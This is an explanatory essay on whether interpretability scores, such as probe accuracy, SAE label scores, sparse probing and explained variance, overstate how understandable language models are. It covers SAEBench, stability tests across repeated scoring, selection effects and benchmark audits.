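# Do interpretability metrics that reward predictive features overstate how understandable models are?

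## Features, probes and the scores given to them

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the values of the network's parameters, often billions of them, and nobody assigns those values a meaning. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that examines a network's internal computation as well as its behaviour. Researchers in this branch cannot inspect every part of a large network by hand, so they use numerical scores to judge which parts they have understood and how well. Many of these scores reward prediction. A part scores well if it predicts a label that people have given to the input, or if a short description of the part predicts when it becomes active. Whether such scores make networks look more understandable than they are depends on what each score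 measures and which parts of the network researchers apply it to.

### From activations to features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Researchers first hoped that each neuron, or individual unit of the network, would respond to one recognisable thing. Some do, but many are "polysemantic", meaning they respond strongly to several things that a person would see as unrelated.

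Researchers have therefore turned to features. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that researchers believe a network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. If the unit vector φ is the direction for "this text is in French", then the dot product φ·x measures how strongly an activation x expresses that property, and adding a multiple of φ to x should push the network towards French. The idea that networks represent features as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

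Representing features as directions may also explain why so many neurons respond to several unrelated features. A network with two dimensions can store three features as unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another. When one feature is present, the dot product with its own direction is 1 and with each of the other two is −0.5, so a cut-off at zero picks out the right feature. When two features are present, the dot product with each of their directions falls to 0.5. Superposition is the hypothesis that large networks also store features this way, with many more features than dimensions, and that this works because few features are present at once. Barez and colleagues stress that this is still a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition.

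A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such features apart. It is a second, smaller network that researchers train to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. The standard version takes an activation x and computes

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, h is the list of dictionary entries with their strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁. The first term penalises bad reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of many entries at once. Each entry of h is a latent. The dictionary is wider than the activation: Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on activations of 2,304 numbers, about seven latents for every dimension.

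That training objective doesn't measure meaning, so a latent is only a candidate feature. One known failure is absorption. When one concept implies another, the penalty on active entries favours a dictionary with one latent for "pig" and another for "mammal, except pigs", because then only one of them has to fire. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) describes how a latent for "starts with S" might fire on 95% of the tokens that start with S but not on an arbitrary 5%. A person who looked at a few dozen examples where it fires would probably call it a clean feature.

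Barez and colleagues accept that a network may use concepts for which people have no words, but they reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that people can interpret. Under that definition every feature is legible, meaning that someone can describe it in words and check the description against its behaviour. The claim that a network's features are legible is then true by definition, and it leaves open how much of the network consists of features. Under a wider definition, in which a feature may or may not be legible, the claim can be tested.

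Scores can mislead in two ways about how understandable a model is. The measure may be faulty, so that a latent gets a high score for a reason that has little to do with whether anyone understands it. Or the measure may be sound for the latents that researchers score, but they may score only latents that were likely to do well. Researchers would need to replace the measure in the first case and score a more representative sample of latents in the second.

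### Three meanings of "predictive"

Researchers call a feature predictive in three situations. The first is when the feature predicts a human label, for example by firing more on reviews that people have marked as positive. The second is when a description predicts where the feature fires, so that a reader given the words "expressions of praise" can guess which tokens will activate it. The third is when the feature affects the network's output, so that turning it up makes approving words more likely to follow. Testing for this effect requires an intervention, such as an ablation, in which a researcher removes or neutralises part of the network and observes how the output changes.

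A latent can do well on one of these counts and badly on another. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B that causes the model to produce words related to reputation. This effect is easy to state, but the texts that activate the latent have no simple description. Its label score, which measures how well a description predicts when the latent fires, was a mediocre 0.6.

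Statisticians have encountered this ambiguity in work on feature importance. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish notions of relevance by defining what would make a feature irrelevant under each. In an invented example, a network that classifies reviews has two latents, A and B, which always fire together and with equal strength on expressions of praise. The network's later layers use A but not B. The outcome of interest is the reviewer's own rating, except in the functional row, where it is the output the network computes from its latents.

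| Notion of relevance | A feature is irrelevant when | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical, marginal | it is independent of the outcome | relevant | relevant |
| Statistical, conditional | it adds no information to that of all the other features | irrelevant | irrelevant |
| Predictive | the best model without it predicts as well as the best model with it | irrelevant | irrelevant |
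| Functional | changing it alone never changes what the function computes | relevant | irrelevant |
| Causal | setting it by intervention never changes the distribution of the outcome | irrelevant | irrelevant |

Both latents pass the marginal test because both are associated with high ratings. Both fail the conditional and predictive tests because either can stand in for the other. Only the functional test separates the latent that the network uses from its idle copy. Both fail the causal test because the outcome is the reviewer's rating, which no change inside the network can alter. When interpretability researchers speak of causal effects, they usually mean effects on the network's own output. With that as the outcome, causal relevance matches functional relevance except in one respect. As Raskutti and colleagues define it, functional relevance does not depend on any distribution of data,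 so a feature counts as relevant even if the output changes only at activations that the network never produces on real text.

We use "task relevance" to mean either how strongly a feature is associated with a chosen label or outcome, or how strongly it affects one. We specify which meaning applies each time.

### Probe accuracy

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a chosen property off a network's activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the parts. There is an original network f, which was trained for some task of its own. There is a property z, such as the part of speech of a word, and a set of examples that carry the right value of z. The researcher runs the examples through f, records the activation f_l(x) at some layer l, and trains a classifier g to guess z from that activation alone. For a yes-or-no property the usual probe is linear: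 it answers yes when w·f_l(x) + b is above zero, and training finds the weights w and the constant b. On examples held back from training,

accuracy = (examples on which the guess equals z) ÷ (all held-out examples)

A probe's accuracy is a number between 0 and 1 that is hard to interpret on its own. Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8% is high or low. If 80% of the test examples have the same label, a probe that ignores the activation and always gives that label scores 80%. Probes also do surprisingly well on networks with random weights, and a flexible probe can memorise its training examples. Researchers correct for memorisation with probe selectivity, which is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on a control task with random labels.

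Even against a good baseline, high probe accuracy shows only that the activation carries information about the property. *Null importance* calls this statistical relevance. Probing takes place after the network is trained and doesn't involve the network's output, so a property can be easy to decode from a layer even if it plays no part in what the network does next.

Selection enters earlier, when the researcher chooses which property to probe for. The researcher has to think of the property, name it and collect labelled examples before scoring a probe. Barez and colleagues observe that most interpretability research deals with concepts that people readily understand, and that concepts which matter to a network's computation but fit no human category remain underexplored. Probing cannot find such concepts because it needs labels for them in advance. Even fifty successful probes for grammar,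 topic and sentiment give no estimate of what else a layer contains.

### Sparse probing

An ordinary probe can use every number in the activation, so it is a poor test of whether a network or a dictionary represents a concept in one place. Sparse probing limits the probe to a few inputs. Karvonen and colleagues include it in SAEBench, a suite of eight evaluations they ran on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Their version uses 35 yes-or-no tasks from five collections of text. The tasks test for a person's profession in short biographies, product category and sentiment in Amazon reviews, language in European parliamentary records, programming language in GitHub code, and topic in news articles. Each task has 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, and no text is longer than 128 tokens.

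For one task, the procedure goes as follows. The SAE converts each token's activation into latent strengths. Averaging over the tokens of a text gives one number per latent per text. For each latent j the evaluators compute

d_j = (mean of latent j over positive examples) − (mean of latent j over negative examples)

and keep the k latents with the largest differences. They then train a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those k numbers and report its accuracy on the test examples. SAEBench uses k = 1, 2 and 5, and its main analysis rests on k = 1, where a single latent has to do the whole job.

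The evaluators also applied the same probe to raw entries of the activation, without any SAE. On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, this baseline had an accuracy of 0.65. All the SAEs did clearly better, which is evidence that they concentrate labelled concepts in fewer places than neurons do. The metric was less useful for comparing SAEs with each other, because their scores fell within a narrow range.

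In sparse probing, researchers choose 35 concepts, then rank the latents by d_j and keep the top k for each concept. With k = 1, at most 35 latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 contribute to the result, or one in every 1,900. With k = 5, the maximum is 175. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that metrics of this kind examine only a fraction of each SAE's latents. The accuracy is a fair measure of whether the dictionary contains a latent for a given concept, but it does not measure the quality of the dictionary as a whole.

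The ranking also uses a difference in means, which measures only how each latent is associated with the concept on its own. Suppose a concept is present exactly when only one of two latents is active, and each latent is active half the time whatever the label. Each latent then has the same mean on positive and negative examples, so d_j is zero for both, and the ranking misses them even though together they determine whether the concept is present. Such combinations are also harder for a person to read, so a procedure that overlooks them will return latents that look simpler than the computation around them. How common these combinations are in language models is an empirical question.

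### Label scores by simulation

Label scores dispense with the list of concepts. They start from a latent or a neuron, ask a language model to describe it, and then measure how well the description lets a language model predict where it fires. (The "label" here is the description. Human labels on the input play no part.)

The method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who used OpenAI's GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. It has three steps. GPT-4 receives stretches of text on which a neuron was active, together with the activations, and writes a short explanation. A language model that has the explanation but not the true activations then predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of some other text; this is the simulation. Finally, the score compares the predictions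 with the truth by means of the Pearson correlation,

r = Σ(a − ā)(â − m) ÷ √[ Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(â − m)² ]

where a is the true activation of a token, â the prediction, ā and m their averages, and the sums run over all tokens of all the sequences together. The score is 1 for a perfect match, about 0 for guesses unrelated to the truth and negative for guesses that run the wrong way. It ignores scale: a simulator that gets the pattern right and every strength at half its true value still scores 1.

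The first results were modest. In its announcement of the same title, OpenAI reported explanations for all 307,200 neurons. Just over 1,000 of them, or about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI said that the vast majority scored poorly. On a sample of 400 of these neurons, Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, puts the average at 0.160. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) found high error rates even among the most confident explanations. The full set of scores therefore did not make the network look very understandable, though the thousand best neurons alone would have given a very different picture.

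Simulation scores are usually computed on "top-and-random" text, which mixes sequences on which the unit fires most strongly with sequences drawn at random. Paulo and colleagues note that this biases the score, and that researchers accept the bias because random text contains so few firings that a reliable estimate would require too much of it. Chen showed that the pooled correlation rewards a predictor both for telling active sequences from inactive ones and for telling active tokens from inactive tokens within a sequence. On the 400 neurons, a predictor that had each sequence's true average but no information about individual tokens would score 0.288, well above GPT-4's 0.160. In OpenAI's files the five most active sequences come first for every neuron, and a rule that predicts activity on those five and nowhere else scores 0.227 without using the explanation. GPT-4 did not see that order,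 so Chen's result does not show that the simulator used this shortcut, but a score of 0.2 on this test does not prove that a description captures anything about which tokens activate the unit.

### Label scores by detection, and SAEBench's fourteen windows

Paulo and colleagues proposed cheaper tests that treat a description as a classifier. In detection, a language model gets the description and several stretches of text, and predicts whether the latent fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, the text comes with some tokens marked, and the model predicts whether the marks are on the tokens where the latent fires. The researchers estimate that each test costs at most a fifth as much as simulation. There is some evidence that both track human judgement. Over 81 descriptions, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. Evaluators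 report detection results as plain accuracy, as balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on active and inactive text), or as the area under a curve that plots the rate of true alarms against the rate of false alarms, where an area of 0.5 is chance.

SAEBench uses detection with plain accuracy, and its recipe is worth following in detail because many later studies have adopted it. Wang and colleagues lay out the steps for a single latent. The evaluators cut windows of 21 tokens from a large sample of text. Twelve windows surround the latent's strongest activations. Seven more come from the remaining activations, with stronger ones more likely to be picked. Ten are random. The language model that writes the description sees ten of the strongest windows and five of the weighted ones, with the active tokens highlighted. That leaves a test set of 14: two of the strongest windows, two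 weighted ones and the ten random ones, shuffled and without highlights. The judge, a small OpenAI model called GPT-4o-mini, reads the description and lists the windows in which it expects the latent to fire. A window counts as active if any token in it exceeds 1% of the latent's peak activation. Then

score = (windows judged correctly) ÷ 14

Suppose the judge gets 12 of the 14 windows right. The score is 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86, which suggests a good description. But if the latent is inactive in all ten random windows, a judge that calls every window inactive gets 10 right and scores 0.71. Twelve correct windows is halfway between that baseline and a perfect score. Balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on active windows and the accuracy on inactive ones, would give the judge that always answers "inactive" 0.5. It would also penalize a missed activation more than a false alarm here, whereas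 plain accuracy counts the two errors equally.

| Judge's answers | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calls every window inactive | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Misses two of the four active windows | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Misses one active window and raises one false alarm | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Finds all four active windows and raises two false alarms | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| All correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score for giving every window the same label is not always 0.71, because it depends on how often the latent fires. With a threshold as low as 1% of the peak, a latent that fires often and weakly will be active in some of the random windows. If it is active in one of them, calling every window inactive scores 9 of 14, or 0.64. If it is active in five, the best single label is "active", which also scores 0.64. A score of 0.86 therefore reflects different amounts of skill for different latents. Ranking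 SAEs by average score still has some value, since all of them are scored the same way, but an average of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of latents are understood.

The test also contains a far higher share of active windows than ordinary text does. It is built with 4 active windows out of 14, whereas Paulo and colleagues report that a typical latent is active in less than 0.01% of contexts. Suppose a description correctly identifies every active window but also raises a false alarm on one inactive window in a hundred. With ten random inactive windows in the test, it would lose a tenth of a point out of 14 on average and score about 0.99. In running text with one active window in 10,000, it would produce around a hundred false alarms for each true firing. The description would still be a fair account of where the latent fires, but it would be very unreliable for predicting whether a given piece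 of text activates it.

### Shortcuts in the test material

Fuzzing has a subtler weakness in how its tests are built, which can let a rule score well without using the description. Chen examined stored fuzzing runs for 500 random latents of GPT-2 small on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents. In 91.3% of the active examples, the strongest activation is at the centre of the text window, because the software crops the text around it. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that did the original scoring. The site does not store the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct them from the software's code. A second rule, which only counts marks and depends less on the reconstruction, scored 0.969.

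The evidence suggests that the language models mostly did not exploit the cue. The cue and the right answer disagreed on only 16 items per scorer, and on those the scorers rarely followed the cue. In a test whose criteria Chen had fixed beforehand, one commercial scorer ranked 49 latents in a similar order with and without the centred crops. Its scores averaged 0.478 with the crops and 0.331 without them, though the two sets of text also differed in length. So label scores may be inflated while the order of the latents stays similar. SAEBench does not have the fuzzing cue, because its windows contain no marks. Chen recommends that evaluators report, next to each score, the best result that any rule can reach on the same items without the description.

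Label scores are reliable if they change little when someone repeats the measurement. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports that pipeline choices account for most of the variance in these scores.

### Which latents and which examples

Probe results depend on which concepts someone chose to list. Label scores need no such list, and evaluators can sample latents at random. SAEBench scores 1,000 latents per SAE. Selection still affects label scores at two points.

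One problem is the reliance on strong activations. Ten of the 15 windows used to write a SAEBench description are those where the latent activates most strongly, and the four active windows in the test are also skewed toward strong activations. Paulo and colleagues compared descriptions that a language model wrote from top examples with descriptions it wrote from the whole range of activation strengths. Descriptions from top examples were short and specific. They were better at ruling out inactive text but failed increasingly on weaker activations. Descriptions from the whole range covered more but were sometimes too broad to mean much. An evaluator who tests only on strong activations will not notice that the narrower descriptions fail on weaker ones, so the latent will seem to detect one clear idea even though that idea explains only its strongest activations and something vaguer explains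 the rest.

SAEBench also excludes inactive latents. It draws its 1,000 from "non-dead" latents, those that fire in a sample of two million tokens, and a latent that fires only a handful of times there cannot supply the 19 active windows that the recipe calls for. How many latents are excluded depends on the text and the length of the passages. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of web text, in passages of 256 tokens, through an SAE with 131,000 latents. On average, 15% of the latents never fired and 30% fired no more than 200 times. With passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, only 5% never fired. On text closer to the training data, the figure was just 1% even with the short passages. Excluding latents that never fire seems harmless, as there is nothing to describe, but the rare ones may include the specialised or unusual parts of the dictionary. Without them, the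 sample represents only the latents that common text activates.

### Explained variance

The last score has nothing to do with words. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that an SAE's reconstruction reproduces:

explained variance = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation and the sums run over all tokens in the sample. An SAE that always returns the average scores 0, and one that reproduces every activation exactly scores 1. A related score, loss recovered, measures how well the network still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Karvonen and colleagues define it as (H* − H₀) ÷ (H_orig − H₀), where H_orig is the network's normal error in predicting the next token, H* is its error with the reconstruction in place, and H₀ is its error when zeros replace the activation.

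The zero baseline makes high values easy to reach, so a reconstruction can score close to 1 and still miss a good deal of the network's behaviour. Suppose the error is 2.5 normally, 12.5 with zeros and 3.0 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then (12.5 − 3.0) ÷ (12.5 − 2.5), or 0.95. Because the error is measured in natural logarithms, the rise of 0.5 means that the typical probability the network gives to the correct next token has fallen by about 40%.

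Neither number measures legibility, and neither was designed to. SAEBench also evaluated principal component analysis, a statistical technique that re-expresses the same activation along new axes, and treated each axis as a latent. The reconstruction was perfect, but nearly all the latents were active all the time. At the opposite extreme, Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could in theory reconstruct everything and offer no meaningful insight. Such an SAE could amount to a list of the activations it was given.

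Selection matters less here than in the other scores, because every latent and every token in the sample contributes. It still affects the score through the choice of which tokens to leave out. SAEBench masks the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, since some SAEs were never trained on them. In GPT-2 small, Chen found that without a special opening token, the first real token had an activation 29.4 times as long as the median of the others. Squared, that is a factor of about 860, so in a text of 128 tokens, one such position would supply nearly nine-tenths of the total squared length. A reconstruction could do well on that position and poorly everywhere else and still score well overall. This is a good reason to mask such tokens, and to check whether an evaluation did so.

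Explained variance is the closest of these scores to a measure of coverage, the share of a network that the identified features account for. However, it covers only the activations at one layer, not the computation that produces or uses them.

High label and reconstruction scores together may not mean that a network is mostly understood. SAEBench found that as dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, label scores and loss recovered, a measure of reconstruction, generally both rose. But absorption got worse in every design, though only slightly in one, so the latents represented whole concepts less faithfully.

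Another reason is that an average label score counts every latent equally, whereas explained variance weights each by how much it contributes to the activations. In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, 900 might fire rarely and be easy to describe, while the other 100 fire constantly and have no clear description. If those 100 carry 70% of the reconstructed variance, the average label score can be high and the explained variance close to 1, even though the easily described latents account for only 30% of what the dictionary reproduces. To detect this, an evaluator would have to weight each latent's label score by its share of the reconstruction.

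## Do the scores stay the same when measured again?

Weighting each latent's label score by its share of the reconstruction helps only if the score is a stable property of the latent. A score that changes when an evaluator picks different example texts depends on the test as much as on the latent. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, a team at ETH Zürich scored the same latents several times, changing one part of the procedure at a time.

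### Repeating four label scores

The team used SAEs for Pythia-160M, a small research language model, and Apertus-8B, a Swiss multilingual model about fifty times its size. They picked latents at random, aiming for about 250 active ones per experiment, and gave each latent four label scores: simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. For purity, a language model rates how clearly each text expresses the described concept, and the score is high if the latent's strongest activations fall on texts that express it clearly.

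The researchers varied four things. They took texts from the Pile (the SAEs' training text), the web collection C4, Wikipedia, and code from GitHub. Five times, they randomly picked 10 example texts from the 100 on which a latent fired most strongly. They had both Google's Gemini Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini write descriptions. They then had Gemini Flash reword each description three times without changing its meaning. Gemini Flash also did all the judging.

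They measured stability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

ICC = variance between latents ÷ (variance between latents + variance within latents)

Variance between latents is high when some latents score higher than others on every run. Variance within latents is how much a single latent's score changes from run to run. The ICC is 1 if every latent keeps its score, and 0 if a latent's score on one run doesn't help predict its score on the next, though estimates can fall slightly below 0. By the usual convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values of 0.75 or more are good. Each cell in the table gives the figure for Pythia first, then the one for Apertus.

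| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Model writing the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

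Rewording a description had little effect on its simulation and detection scores, so those scores depend mainly on its meaning. Rewording changed fuzzing scores a great deal.

Changing the texts had a much larger effect. The ICCs for draws are all poor, even though the latent, the model and the text collection stay the same from draw to draw. For one Pythia latent, Gemini Flash wrote almost the same description on all five draws, about algebraic equations and variable assignments. The simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

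Detection and simulation have low ICCs for different reasons. Average detection scores on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 across the draws, but individual latents scored too similarly to be distinguished with only twenty texts. The test used ten active and ten inactive texts, so scores moved in steps of 0.05, and the typical spread between latents was about one step.

Simulation scores did vary. Their average on Pythia ranged from −0.12 to 0.52 across five draws, and the same draws gave nearly the same pattern on Apertus. If each latent's examples were an independent random sample, the differences should largely average out over 150 or more latents. The matching patterns suggest that something common to a whole draw, perhaps the order of the texts, affected all latents alike, and other pipelines may not share that problem. The tests may also have been too small. The paper describes simulation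 as a token-by-token test, but the prompt it prints calls for one number per text, and a correlation over 10 or 20 texts can easily vary by 0.2 or 0.3 by chance.

The order of the latents changed from one draw to another, which a shift affecting all latents equally would not cause. On Pythia, the ten latents with the best simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another slightly less than two random sets of ten would, and two random sets from that pool share fewer than one latent on average. Overlap was also at chance for simulation and detection on Apertus. For detection on Pythia, it was about twice chance, but the uncertainty range included chance. Fuzzing was the exception, with four to six times the chance overlap, though that is only two or three shared latents out of ten. When only the wording changed, the ten best latents for detection were nearly the same each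 time.

### Different texts, different labels

A low ICC across text collections is harder to interpret, because a latent for legal language may correctly score low on computer code. But scores also differed between the Pile and C4, which both consist largely of general web text.

The descriptions are more worrying. For one Apertus latent, Gemini Flash wrote "headings, titles, or introductory sections" on the Pile, physical properties of objects on C4, attributions of statements or beliefs on Wikipedia, and assembly code on GitHub. All four descriptions had simulation scores between 0.68 and 0.82. The paper presents this as a case of stability, and the scores were fairly stable, but an evaluator who used only one of these collections would have ended up with a description that scored well and that the other three contradict.

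Researchers had found this problem before SAEs came into use. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The sentences that most activated a neuron could suggest one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. They traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. They advised testing any proposed meaning on several datasets, which a label score computed on a single dataset does not do.

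### Pipeline choices and SAE designs

Researchers often use label scores to decide which SAE design is better, so the ETH team also compared three designs on each model. They estimated how much of the variation in scores came from the design and how much from each of the four pipeline choices. The design accounted for 3% or less in every combination of score and model except one of the eight, detection on Apertus, where the paper's results table gives 15% and its text gives 11%. The random draw accounted for about half of the variation in simulation scores and more than 60% in purity scores. The design and the four pipeline choices add up to about 100%, so these percentages leave out lasting differences between latents.

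Comparing the combined effect of four pipeline choices with that of one design choice is somewhat lopsided, but the text collection alone affected the scores more than the design did in every case. The result covers only three designs, one layer per model and one judging model. It means that two papers using different texts or draws can report different scores for equally good SAEs. The team recommends that evaluators repeat their scoring on several draws and publish the ICC alongside the scores.

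### Choosing the best scorers

This kind of noise raises some scores and lowers others, so it does not by itself make latents look better than they are. But when researchers select the latents with the highest scores, those scores tend to be too high.

Suppose 100 latents all have a true score of 0.60, and each measurement adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.10. The ten highest scorers will average about 0.77 on the first measurement but about 0.60 on a second, because their true scores are also 0.60. The effect grows with the number of latents. Among 16,384 latents, the size of the Pythia dictionary, the ten highest scorers would average about 0.95 on the first measurement.

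Real latents do differ in quality, so some of a high score is usually deserved. If true scores and errors both follow a bell curve, then

expected second score = overall average + ICC × (first score − overall average)

If ten latents average 0.77 in a group with an overall average of 0.60, they should average about 0.75 when measured again with an ICC of 0.9. With an ICC of 0.5, the expected average falls to about 0.69. With an ICC of 0.18, the value for detection across draws on Pythia, it falls to about 0.63, because most of the latents' apparent advantage was luck.

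A paper that illustrates an SAE with its best-scoring latents therefore makes the SAE look more understandable than it is, both because those latents are unrepresentative and because their scores are too high. Researchers can easily correct the scores by choosing latents on one set of texts and reporting their scores on another. The average score of randomly chosen latents isn't inflated in this way.

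### An audit of SAEBench

Averages over many latents are also much steadier than individual scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran SAEBench's evaluations five times with different random seeds on the same SAE, which has about 65,000 latents and was trained on Gemma-2-2B. The average label score over 1,000 latents was 0.839, with a standard deviation of 0.004 between runs. This is compatible with the ETH results, because most of the error in individual scores cancels out when so many are averaged.

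Other SAEBench metrics were noisier. Chanin calculated how much two SAEs' scores must differ, with one measurement each, before the difference is likely to be real. The threshold was 0.016 for label scores and 0.035 for sparse probing with one latent. For targeted probe perturbation, at one common setting, it was 0.083, almost as large as the average score of 0.094.

Repeatability does not establish validity. A score that counted the letters in a latent's description would come out the same every time for a fixed description, and it would measure nothing of interest. Chanin therefore also tested whether the metrics respond to the quality of an SAE. Two of them did badly:

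- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several related classes, such as four professions. Evaluators remove the N latents that matter most to one probe and check whether that probe loses more accuracy than the others.
- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) uses a probe that has learned from biased data, such as biographies in which profession and gender always go together. Evaluators remove the N latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.

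TPP and SCR both reward latents for their association with a label and for their effect on a probe. Chanin trained four SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them repeatedly during training. When N was 50 or more, both scores fell over time for all four SAEs. At the standard setting of N = 10, SCR fell for two of the four, while TPP rose for all four. Chanin takes a falling score as a sign that a metric responds to something other than quality. That inference isn't certain, because SAE training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and an SAE could become worse at isolating concepts as it trains longer.

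Chanin tested TPP and SCR more directly by training 35 SAEs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known features and measuring how closely each SAE's latents matched the true directions. At N = 10, TPP scores were essentially uncorrelated with this match (rank correlation −0.03). For SCR, the correlation was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at N = 10, a perfect dictionary made from the true features had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. Chanin advises against using either metric.

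Sparse probing did better. Its rank correlations with the true match ran from 0.48 to 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs could at least partly represent. But it also overstated how good the SAEs were. With 16 latents per probe, accuracy at detecting single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained SAE, while the average match with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A probe can combine several imperfect latents into a nearly perfect prediction.

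### A probing metric that improved

The most reliable metric in the audit, apart from reconstruction measures, was sae-probes, a larger version of sparse probing. It covers 113 datasets, up from five in the original, and tunes each probe by cross-validation, which tests settings on held-back parts of the training data. With one latent per probe, the standard deviation between runs was 0.001, compared with 0.009 for the original.

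Sae-probes also distinguished between SAEs better. Chanin trained four slightly different versions of one SAE design, each from three random seeds. Only 7 of the 34 scores showed differences between the versions that were clearly greater than chance. Four of these measured reconstruction, two came from sae-probes, and one came from RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can edit one fact about an entity without disturbing others. On several other metrics, including the original one-latent probing score, a different version scored best with each seed.

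More data and better-tuned probes can therefore make a predictive metric less noisy and better at distinguishing between SAEs. How well the larger suite tracks true features is still unknown, because Chanin ran only ordinary sparse probing on the artificial data.

### What a stable label score can miss

Chanin couldn't check label scores on the artificial data because it contains no text to describe. Another experiment in the audit showed that label scores can stay the same when an SAE's decoder is damaged. The encoder determines when each latent fires, and the decoder determines what the latent contributes to the rebuilt activation. Chanin shuffled the decoder so that every latent fired exactly as before but contributed another latent's direction. The average label score was 0.790 before and after, and the results of both versions of sparse probing also barely changed. TPP and SCR, which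 had failed the other tests, fell to about zero.

A high label score is evidence about when a latent fires, but not about what it does to the activation. Detection and fuzzing also don't measure how strongly a latent fires. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) built 80 artificial features and gave each a correct description and a wrong one that swapped the contexts of strong and medium activation. Scores in the style of detection and fuzzing were higher for the correct description on at most 22 features, as expected, since both descriptions predict firing in the same places. A score based on predicted strength, as in simulation, was higher for the correct description on 67. The correct description scored higher on all 80 in Zhang and Wang's own test, in which a language model ranks three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent.

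They then applied this ranking test to hundreds of SAEs and grouped latents by their average share of total activation. This comes close to weighting latents by how much they contribute, which an ordinary average label score does not do. The language model got the whole order right 61.8% of the time for the quarter of latents with the largest shares and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing. The latents that contribute most are thus slightly harder to describe on average, though about a third of the SAEs did not show this gap.

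### Latents that fail to fire

Most of the active texts used in label scores come from places where the latent is already known to fire, so the scores also reveal little about similar texts on which it doesn't fire. Someone who reads ten harmful requests that activate a latent may conclude that it detects harmful requests in general, when it detects only some of them.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 texts that activate a given latent and asked for ten new texts of the same kind. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new texts on which it fires. The researchers did not use written descriptions of the latents, so that a poor description could not make a good latent look unreliable.

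They applied the test to an SAE with about a million latents on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 (just under 2%) fired on at most a fifth. A score of 0.9 on SAEBench's test requires at least 13 correct windows out of 14, so these latents had nearly perfect scores.

To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human annotators, one of whom was an author, rated 102 texts without knowing where each came from. They judged 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate a latent to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of texts that did activate it, so the failures to activate were mostly due to the latents rather than the quality of the texts.

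Most highly scored latents passed the test, but the sample favoured latents that were likely to pass. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or that often stopped firing on shortened versions of their example texts. Together, these filters removed 79% of the original sample of 10,000 latents. We don't know how often the excluded latents miss matching text.

Larger dictionaries make the problem worse. Average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with a million. Label scores in SAEBench generally rose with dictionary size, so an evaluator who looked only at those scores could miss that the latents were detecting the concepts in their labels less reliably.

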